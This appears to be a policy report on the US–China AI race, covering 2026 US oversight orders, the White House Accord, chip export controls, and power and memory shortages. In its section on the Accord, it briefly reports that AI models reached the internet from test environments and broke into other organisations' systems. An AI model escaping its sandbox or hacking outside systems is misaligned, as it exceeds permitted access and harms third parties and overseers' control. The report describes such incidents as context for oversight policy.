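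This is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but a weaker one to domestic safety rules. How much those rules set the United States back depends on how much time they take, and publishing a safety plan takes very little. If China is as far behind as the institute thinks, the United States can also accept some delay for testing.

People who believe in the race can still support regulation. Biden's officials feared China but still required companies to report their safety tests. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States militarily, told Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.

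### Oversight that came from security fears

The June 2026 order restored part of what Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. Companies may share new models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. They also help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access so they can fix their software. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls this a major change from the earlier hands-off approach.

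The order does not compel companies to share anything, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out. The government also did not publish the framework that explains how the reviews work, so outsiders can't judge their quality. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies with open-weight models did not know whether they could take part, and feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of advocacy groups, asked Trump to release the framework.

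On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

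Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign adversaries. Rivalry between states therefore helped give the government a power over AI releases that Congress had never granted for safety. Biden's order had relied on a similar source of authority, the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. But export controls are not well suited to safety, because a model can be dangerous even if no foreigner uses it.

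Military policy also combines haste with caution. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while making sure their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### What the White House Accord requires

By September the most pressing worry was about AI systems that acted on their own. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'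 Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model itself.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
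4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

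In December the administration added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments, but they don't create a penalty for breaking them.

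Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it audits safety but leaves every company free to choose its speed. In Gan's model, labs race harder when safety improves. The table shows how much harder they race when every lab has to spend more of its compute on safety.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute racing labs put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
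| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

In the last row, the labs have no compute left for customers. No real company could afford that, but it happens in the model because the labs' calculations ignore customer revenue. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much the labs would speed up. It also doesn't measure how well audits work. If an auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed a release to fix it, the accord would slow that company a little. Gan's main point holds despite both objections, because nothing in the accord gives anyone the authority to stop a release or limit the pace of research.

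Turning the accord into law, as its text suggests, would make the audits binding on the companies but still let them set their own speed. A limit on speed could also conflict with antitrust law, which competitors may break by agreeing to hold back a product. Gan suggests that regulators could treat agreements about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

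### The case against sacrificing regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, made the most developed argument against this use of the China threat in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The paper criticizes what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. This belief makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down a lot, and the lead adds more to security than the lack of rules takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

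There is good evidence that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to Abiri, and R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by only four months. But supporters of deregulation can use the same figures to argue that a 90-day review could use up most of a four-month lead.

How much rules slow companies down depends on the rule. Abiri relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found its effects on competitiveness are generally small. But the effects of limiting factory emissions are a poor guide to the effects of a rule that makes a company wait. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea" but could greatly reduce innovation and speed.

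A company can usually keep doing research while it waits to release a model, so the delay does less harm to its work. The secret federal framework may change this. According to Fortune, it keeps models in high-security environments during the review and limits employees' access to them. Since developers now use their newest models to help build the next ones, this limit would slow research as well as sales. It would also address the risks of a company using an unreleased model itself, which many earlier proposals ignored.

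Events have mostly supported Abiri's 2025 warning that cyberattacks would be among the gravest near-term dangers of deregulation. In 2026 the administration itself decided that it needed to see powerful models before release, largely because of the damage they could do to banks and other critical systems. Biden's order might not have prevented the problem, because it required companies to report to the government but gave the government no power to block a release.

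The weakest part of Abiri's argument is the claim that deregulation is mutual. Abiri describes a system in which each country's race for advantage leaves all of them more vulnerable. If fear of a rival were steadily stripping away rules on both sides, we would not expect the United States to have added a review in June 2026, or China to have included loss of control among the dangers in its official safety framework. Alarming models and embarrassing incidents at least partly reversed the direction in Washington while the rivalry continued.

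### Without the rivalry

American companies would have fought many of these rules even if China had no AI industry, because safety rules cost them money. In 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's AI law proved too strict, a threat unrelated to China. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation doesn't prove influence, but it suggests that the companies would have had a hearing at the White House without mentioning China.

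The rivalry gives AI companies an argument that can persuade people who don't care about their profits. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. The Senate's 99–1 vote shows this is an exaggeration. Voters may not be persuaded either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

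Without the rivalry, Trump would probably still have repealed Biden's order, and Newsom would probably still have vetoed SB 1047. The rivalry's effect on the review period in the June order is less certain, because the industry and the president's wish to stay ahead of China both pushed toward a shorter one. But without a foreign adversary, the government would have had fewer legal tools to make Anthropic withdraw its models.

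The absence of a limit on the speed of AI development is the hardest case to explain by company lobbying. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that two weeks before the accord, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were publicly supporting a coordinated slowdown, while Trump rejected one and gave the contest with China as his reason. The executives may have found it easy to support a policy that they expected him to refuse, but they were still asking for a restraint that companies usually resist.

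## Does a shortage of chips slow the race or make it riskier?

A shortage of chips slows AI development, but slower development is safer only if AI gets much harder to make safe as it becomes more capable. The effect also depends on who runs short. American export controls have helped to leave Chinese developers with much less compute than American ones, yet in December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind the best models on public sale. American developers have shown little sign of using this lead to be more careful, because their closest competitors are each other.

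### When compute costs everyone more

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which developers have to buy their compute. Each developer divides what it buys between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces its chance of causing a disaster. Winning is worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everybody suffers a further loss. Two equations describe what the compute achieves:

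performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance grows. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 4 means four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance of avoiding one.

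When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles performance and the threshold for θ is 1. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ):

- If θ is 2, the factor is 2^(0.5 − 1), or about 0.71.
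- If θ is 0.5, the factor is 2^(0.5 − 0.25), or about 1.19.

More compute would lower a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 80% to 74% if θ is 2, but raise it to 83% if θ is 0.5. A shortage that halved the developer's compute would instead raise the chance from 80% to 85% if θ is 2, because a weaker AI is so much easier to make safe, and lower it to 77% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when developers can also change how they divide their compute.

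Nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues say it might be low or even negative for self-driving cars, since customers won't buy a car that performs well but crashes. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which training larger chatbots to be harmless worked about as well as training them to be helpful. But training a chatbot to refuse bad requests is very different from keeping a superintelligence under human control. Anthropic's biology tests took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in, which suggests that at least some safety work gets harder as models improve.

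In the model, every developer also stays in the race whatever compute costs, and no new one joins. A real shortage might drive out weaker companies or discourage newcomers, and in Gan's main model a race between two labs is much safer than a race between three. Expensive chips could therefore reduce the danger even if θ is low. Jensen and colleagues reached their results by testing many combinations of numbers on a computer, so the results are reliable patterns in the model and not mathematical proofs.

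### When only one rival pays more

An export control makes compute scarcer for one side only. The next table compares this with a general shortage, using the model's solutions for two equally productive developers. The numbers are invented. Each developer starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the loss from a disaster is half the value of winning. As before, α and β are 0.5.

| Who pays four times as much for compute | Chance of disaster if θ is 2 | Chance of disaster if θ is 0.5 |
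|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | 19% | 19% |
| Both developers | 16.5% | 23.2% |
| Only one developer | 17.1% | 20.9% |

If θ is 2, penalising one developer makes both safer. The penalised developer builds a weaker AI, which is easier to make safe, and the leader feels less pressure and takes more care. If θ is 0.5, the leader still becomes slightly safer, but the penalised developer's own chance of causing a disaster rises from 10% to about 13%, because it has less compute for safety and the weakness of its AI doesn't make up for that.

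Jensen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modelling what happens when compute becomes cheaper for one developer. When safety gets only a little harder with performance, giving the discount to the stronger developer is worse than giving it to the weaker one, because the wider gap forces the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When safety gets much harder, favouring the stronger developer is better. If only the winner can cause a disaster, favouring the stronger developer is better in almost every case, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful.

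In the model, a small discount on compute for one developer often increases the danger, while an enormous one makes disaster extremely unlikely. With an enormous discount, the developer's rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. This assumes that developers want performance only to win. A company that also earns money from every improvement would have a reason to keep hurrying even with no close rival.

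A chip embargo would have to be extremely effective to create that kind of lead. Even then, the leaders would be several American companies with access to the same chips, and cutting off China would not widen the gap between, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Do developers short of compute neglect safety?

There seems to be no good measurement of whether a chip shortage reduces the compute that AI companies devote to safety. Companies rarely say how much they use for it. The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which never received the fifth of the company's compute it was promised. OpenAI was short of compute at the time, but it was also one of the best-supplied developers in the world, so it would be wrong to blame the shortage alone.

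Chinese developers offer a rough comparison for judging whether scarcity squeezes out safety work, since they have much less compute. Until recently, they published safety reports for very few of their models. Law, customers and public attention probably explain more of the difference from other developers than compute does, since a safety report takes little compute and several of the same companies began commissioning outside tests in 2026, while chips were still scarce.

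The share of compute that a developer spends on safety can also be a misleading measure of danger, because a developer with a weaker AI may need less safety work. In the example above, if θ is 2 and compute becomes four times as expensive for both developers, the share that each spends on safety falls from 67% to 53%, yet a disaster becomes less likely. If θ is 0.5, the same price increase raises the share from 33% to 40%, and a disaster becomes more likely.

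### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts". Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, sees a sharper break between the Biden administration, which wrote hundreds of pages of technical rules to get as large a lead over China as possible, and the Trump administration, which has made deals.

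| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden's administration restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 and December 2024 | It updates and tightens the rules |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the whole world into three tiers of access to chips |
| May 2025 | Trump's administration announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
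| August 2025 | Nvidia and its competitor AMD may resume some sales to China if they give the government 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, for a 25% cut |
| January 2026 | H200 exports move from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | New rules restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

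The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers the H200 and less powerful chips. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, requires the seller to certify that exports won't delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity needed for American chips. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

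These conditions protect American developers' supply of chips and therefore their ability to move fast. None of them requires those developers to do anything about safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Chips that China did not want

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

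By then, much of the obstruction came from Beijing. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said the Chinese government was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries came in August, but Chinese companies had to keep most of their chips outside mainland China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips.

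In November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended in October. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company didn't explain the decision.

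An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, with more memory. The chips in Hong Kong therefore have roughly as much compute as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, or about a third of OpenAI's. A government determined to reach AGI as fast as possible would almost certainly have let them in. By keeping them out, Beijing accepted slower AI development to protect the market for Chinese chips. This supports the view that it is not yet racing all-out to AGI.

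### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have obtained American compute by other routes. The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

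Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). His admission is notable because he has an interest in playing the problem down, but it doesn't show how much smuggling takes place.

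Smuggling was often unnecessary, because a Chinese company could rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress in 2025 that controls on physical exports didn't cover such rentals. The rules on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also caused confusion. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that sales to these subsidiaries needed a licence, but Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever had a gap.

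The November 2026 rule addresses renting directly. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The threshold is low, at about 570 chips of the highest performance that the January rule allows. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies operating there.

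If the government enforces it, this rule could matter more than the H200 decisions, because rented chips were one of the few large sources of compute that neither government had fully closed to Chinese companies. The rule is too recent to have measurably affected any model.

### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary with the method. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at about 3%.

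These percentages are hard to interpret. Abiri put the gap at 2% in 2025, while Bloomberg Intelligence found an average of at least 10% for a later year, so the two sources can't be measuring the same thing. The percentage gap also shrinks as the leading models approach full marks on a test, even if the real difference in ability stays the same.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in hacking ability. Both figures somewhat understate the American companies' lead, because these companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

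A gap of three months doesn't prove that the controls failed, because without them China might have caught up completely or overtaken the United States. American companies also spend far more money, so even a larger gap wouldn't prove that the controls worked. The effect of the controls can't be measured because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited access to American chips.

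tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the gap has two parts with different causes. Some Chinese capability is home-grown, from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader with much less compute, but it can't easily get ahead, because it needs the leader's model to copy.

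The value of an American lead depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. If distillation explains much of it, an American slowdown would slow China too, and a three-month lead might last much longer than three months. If China's progress is mostly independent, it would catch up as expected. Better protection against distillation would help in either case, without taking chips away from anyone.

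### Did the controls buy time for safety?

Supporters of export controls can make a good argument that a bigger lead lets the leader be careful. The argument holds only if the controls slow China down and American developers use the extra time for safety.

Reasonable evidence suggests that chip shortages slow China down. Beijing acknowledged a training bottleneck in its policy, and Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia and sought approval for Nvidia's H200s, which the company's newer chips have surpassed. The Chinese companies would have had little reason to do so if Chinese chips were plentiful and just as good.

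The evidence that American developers have used the time for safety is much weaker. Officials usually justify the controls as a way to keep the lead itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). When OpenAI shortened its tests, the competitors it reportedly had in mind were mostly American. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model applies when it clearly leads every competitor, so a lead over China alone isn't enough.

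The extra time could still become useful if American companies agreed to slow down together, or if the government made them, because the lead over China would determine how long they could do so without falling behind. Export controls are therefore better seen as making a future slowdown easier than as having already made AI safer. A three-month lead wouldn't allow much of a slowdown, though, unless China slowed down as well.

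### Efficiency and Chinese chips

Critics say the controls backfired because Chinese companies learned to do more with fewer chips. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, whereas Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. Scarcity is a plausible cause of this difference. But more efficient methods are useful to any company, and American developers can copy published techniques and run them on far more chips. Greater efficiency has helped China stay close without giving it an obvious advantage over its competitors.

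The effect on Chinese chipmaking may last longer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says the risks of controlling compute include evasion and "decoupling", in which a country builds its own separate supply. Bauerle Danzman sees a legitimate debate over whether denying China chips holds it back or speeds its drive for self-sufficiency by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a captive market.

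The events of 2026 suggest that this process is hard to reverse. As Chan pointed out, China already planned to build a chip industry before 2022, and the controls made the plan urgent. When Washington then offered to sell H200s, Beijing restricted imports, which kept the home market captive for Chinese chipmakers. By August, according to James, Chinese-made chips dominated that market. A country whose supply has been cut off once has a reason to keep paying for its own factories, even when better foreign chips are available again.

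Export controls reduce how much compute China has for now, but in the long run they may leave China with a chip industry that the United States can neither cut off nor easily monitor. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms partly because so few companies make AI chips. A separate Chinese supply would make compute harder to govern, including under a future agreement that depended on counting chips.

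### What the controls did to trust

According to Bauerle Danzman, China spent decades building up its chip industry because it expected the United States to use its technological position coercively. Export controls gave Beijing evidence for that belief, so it is difficult to say how much trust the controls destroyed and how much was already missing.

The American and Chinese governments have evidently been able to talk even as the controls tightened. Trump approved the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, although better relations didn't persuade Beijing to accept the chips. When the November 2026 rule came out, he was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. He suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

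The way Washington has used the export controls may do more harm than the controls themselves. If the United States says that a chip is too dangerous for China to have and then allows its sale in return for a 25% cut, Beijing has less reason to believe American proposals made in the name of safety. The inconsistency also weakens allies' trust. The Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, although Chinese customers account for nearly 30% of the company's sales. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese would keep giving up this business while Washington makes exceptions for a fee. This is one scholar's criticism of the Trump administration, but the weakness is real because the controls depend on machines that American companies don't make.

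### The memory shortage

AI developers everywhere now face a memory shortage that no government imposed. AI chips need large amounts of very fast memory to supply them with data, and memory makers can't keep up with demand. Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) reports that Nvidia warned about shortages of memory components in August 2026. Nvidia also forecast 70% revenue growth for the next fiscal year, so the shortage was not halting the industry.

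Much of the cost of the memory shortage falls on people who buy phones and computers. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of all memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026. AI companies can outbid phone makers, so memory may limit their growth less than the size of the shortage suggests.

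Whether more expensive memory makes AI safer depends on θ, as in Jensen and colleagues' model, but long contracts add two effects that the model leaves out. Start-ups that can't get memory may never enter the race, which limits the number of competitors. And a company that has committed billions of dollars to future chips has a strong reason to use them, so the contracts could make it more expensive for that company to pause, even though the shortage slows everyone down.

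### Taiwan

The most dangerous shortage would begin in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200 there. Chipmaking has several chokepoints, which are stages of supply where so few firms or countries have control that one can cut others off. Sastry and colleagues name chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits. China controls other chokepoints, such as rare-earth metals. But Taiwan's factories are an unusual chokepoint because a war over the island could destroy the supply for both sides.

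A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would slow the race sharply but not stop it. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and at first the companies with the most chips would keep their advantage. But they could no longer add computing power at the pace of recent years. A drought in Taiwan could also interrupt chip production, though probably for a much shorter time.

Dependence on Taiwan can discourage war, because a country that needs the island's chips has a reason to keep the factories running. American export controls weaken this reason for China. A country that can't buy the best chips loses less if the factories stop, and even less once it has its own factories. If China becomes self-sufficient while American developers still rely on TSMC, a crisis in Taiwan would hurt the United States more than China and could even help China catch up.

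Fear of a decisive strategic advantage would make this more dangerous. If Beijing believed that an American company was about to build a superintelligence, stopping the supply of new chips would be one of the few ways to delay it. Clancy and Naugle's model allows for attacks on a rival's supplies, and the losing bloc attacked the leader in quite a few of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' role-playing games.

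Chips alone are unlikely to start a war. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, and an invasion would carry enormous military and economic risks whatever happened to TSMC. Nothing public suggests that Beijing thinks a decisive American lead is close, either. If Beijing thought so, it would probably have accepted the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong first.

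## Do limits on electricity and raw materials slow the race or intensify it?

Electricity shortages are delaying some AI data centres, mainly in the United States. They also lead companies and governments to build more power plants, which could speed up the race in the 2030s. Raw materials have so far mattered more as leverage between the United States and China than as a limit on compute. Both kinds of scarcity could make developers less careful, but this claim is based more on arguments and models than on measurements of what companies do.

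### The size of the demand

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The agency now projects about 1,000 TWh for 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). This figure comes from its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*), which assumes that governments roughly follow the policies they have announced.

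An increase of 515 TWh over five years averages 103 TWh a year, equivalent to adding about 12 gigawatts of constant demand every year. OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the world would have to supply about six times that much additional power each year.

That is a small part of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* projects that total consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, or about 1,050 TWh a year, and that data centres would account for only about a tenth of the growth. But AI is difficult to supply because it needs so much power in one place. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with about 50 gigawatts of projected capacity, an average of more than half a gigawatt each. Anthropic expects that training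 a frontier model in 2028 will take a 5-gigawatt data centre, more than twice the power that all of OpenAI's computers drew at the end of 2025.

The IEA expects these limits to slow the industry. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. The agency projects that it will triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year. It says bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the next few years, despite booming investment.

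Slower growth in electricity use doesn't mean equally slow progress in AI. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But developers keep launching new uses, such as AI agents and video generation, that can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply.

### Why data centres wait for power

Developers can often build a data centre faster than anyone can supply it with electricity. Before connecting a large customer or power plant, a grid operator has to check whether the existing lines can carry the extra power, and often has to build new ones. Fortune (2026) cites Berkeley Lab research showing that American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating commercially. Companies typically ask to receive power within two years.

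More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are stuck waiting to connect to the grid, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These include wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The agency thinks better grid equipment and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them fairly soon. For example, a data centre might get connected earlier if it agreed to use less electricity when the grid is under strain.

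Equipment is scarce too. Transformers, which convert grid power to a voltage that buildings can use, took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take five years, according to The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

Some companies avoid the grid by building their own gas power plants. Without the grid as backup, they need spare generators, and the IEA calculates that a data centre has to install 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. Because turbines are also in short supply, the agency doubts that this route is quicker for the industry as a whole.

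Companies are willing to pay for such plants because electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly uses 8.76 TWh a year, which costs about $610 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. If its chips cost $30 billion and stay useful for five years, each month they sit idle wastes $500 million, almost as much as a year's electricity. These prices are only illustrative, but they show why a higher electricity price does little to slow a frontier developer, while the lack of a grid connection can stop it.

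### How many projects are late?

The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Latitude Media reports that the firm counted 140 projects with at least 16 gigawatts of planned capacity, of which only 5 gigawatts was under construction. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects were late. Some news outlets turned this forecast into a claim that half of America's planned data centres faced delay or cancellation.

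Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, call the claim in their title badly wrong. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks construction through satellite images and local filings. Over six months, their forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented data centres by less than 5%. They say that most of the late projects were announcements without financing, equipment or a grid connection, and could never have opened in 2026.

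Announcements can be misleading. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 311 gigawatts of this is for data centres that will never be built. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and has an interest in discrediting cheaper ones, but its explanation fits Sightline's own finding that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers.

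Serious projects do stall, however. Oracle is developing a campus in New Mexico for Stargate, the data-centre programme it runs with OpenAI and the investor SoftBank. The campus was to have two gas power plants, each expected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter pollution rules apply. State officials calculated that one could emit 521 tons and the other 388. In April 2026 Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029.

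Other companies have changed their plans. Semafor reports that Google bought the power developer Intersect Power, while Microsoft cancelled some leases and announced smaller data centres than some of its competitors. Fortune reported in March 2026 that analysts expected the largest developers' spending to grow more slowly that year, partly because Google and Meta had chosen to rely on the grid instead of building independent power plants.

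The evidence therefore suggests that these limits slow the race, but unevenly. Rich, experienced companies mostly get the power they need, while newcomers have to wait. This could leave fewer competitors at the frontier, which reduces the danger in Gan's model of racing labs but increases it in Polborn's.

### The "electron gap"

China adds generating capacity about eight times as fast as the United States. The 2024 figures below come from OpenAI. The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) reports China's official figure for 2025. The American figure for 2025 is what developers planned as of that August, according to *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

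| Year | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 429 GW added | 51 GW added | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 543 GW added | 64 GW planned | 8.5 |

These numbers measure what the plants could produce at full power. Solar and wind made up 434 of China's 543 gigawatts, and their average output is far below their full power. China also needs more new power for uses other than AI, since the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that its electricity demand will grow by 5.5% in 2026, compared with about 2% in the United States.

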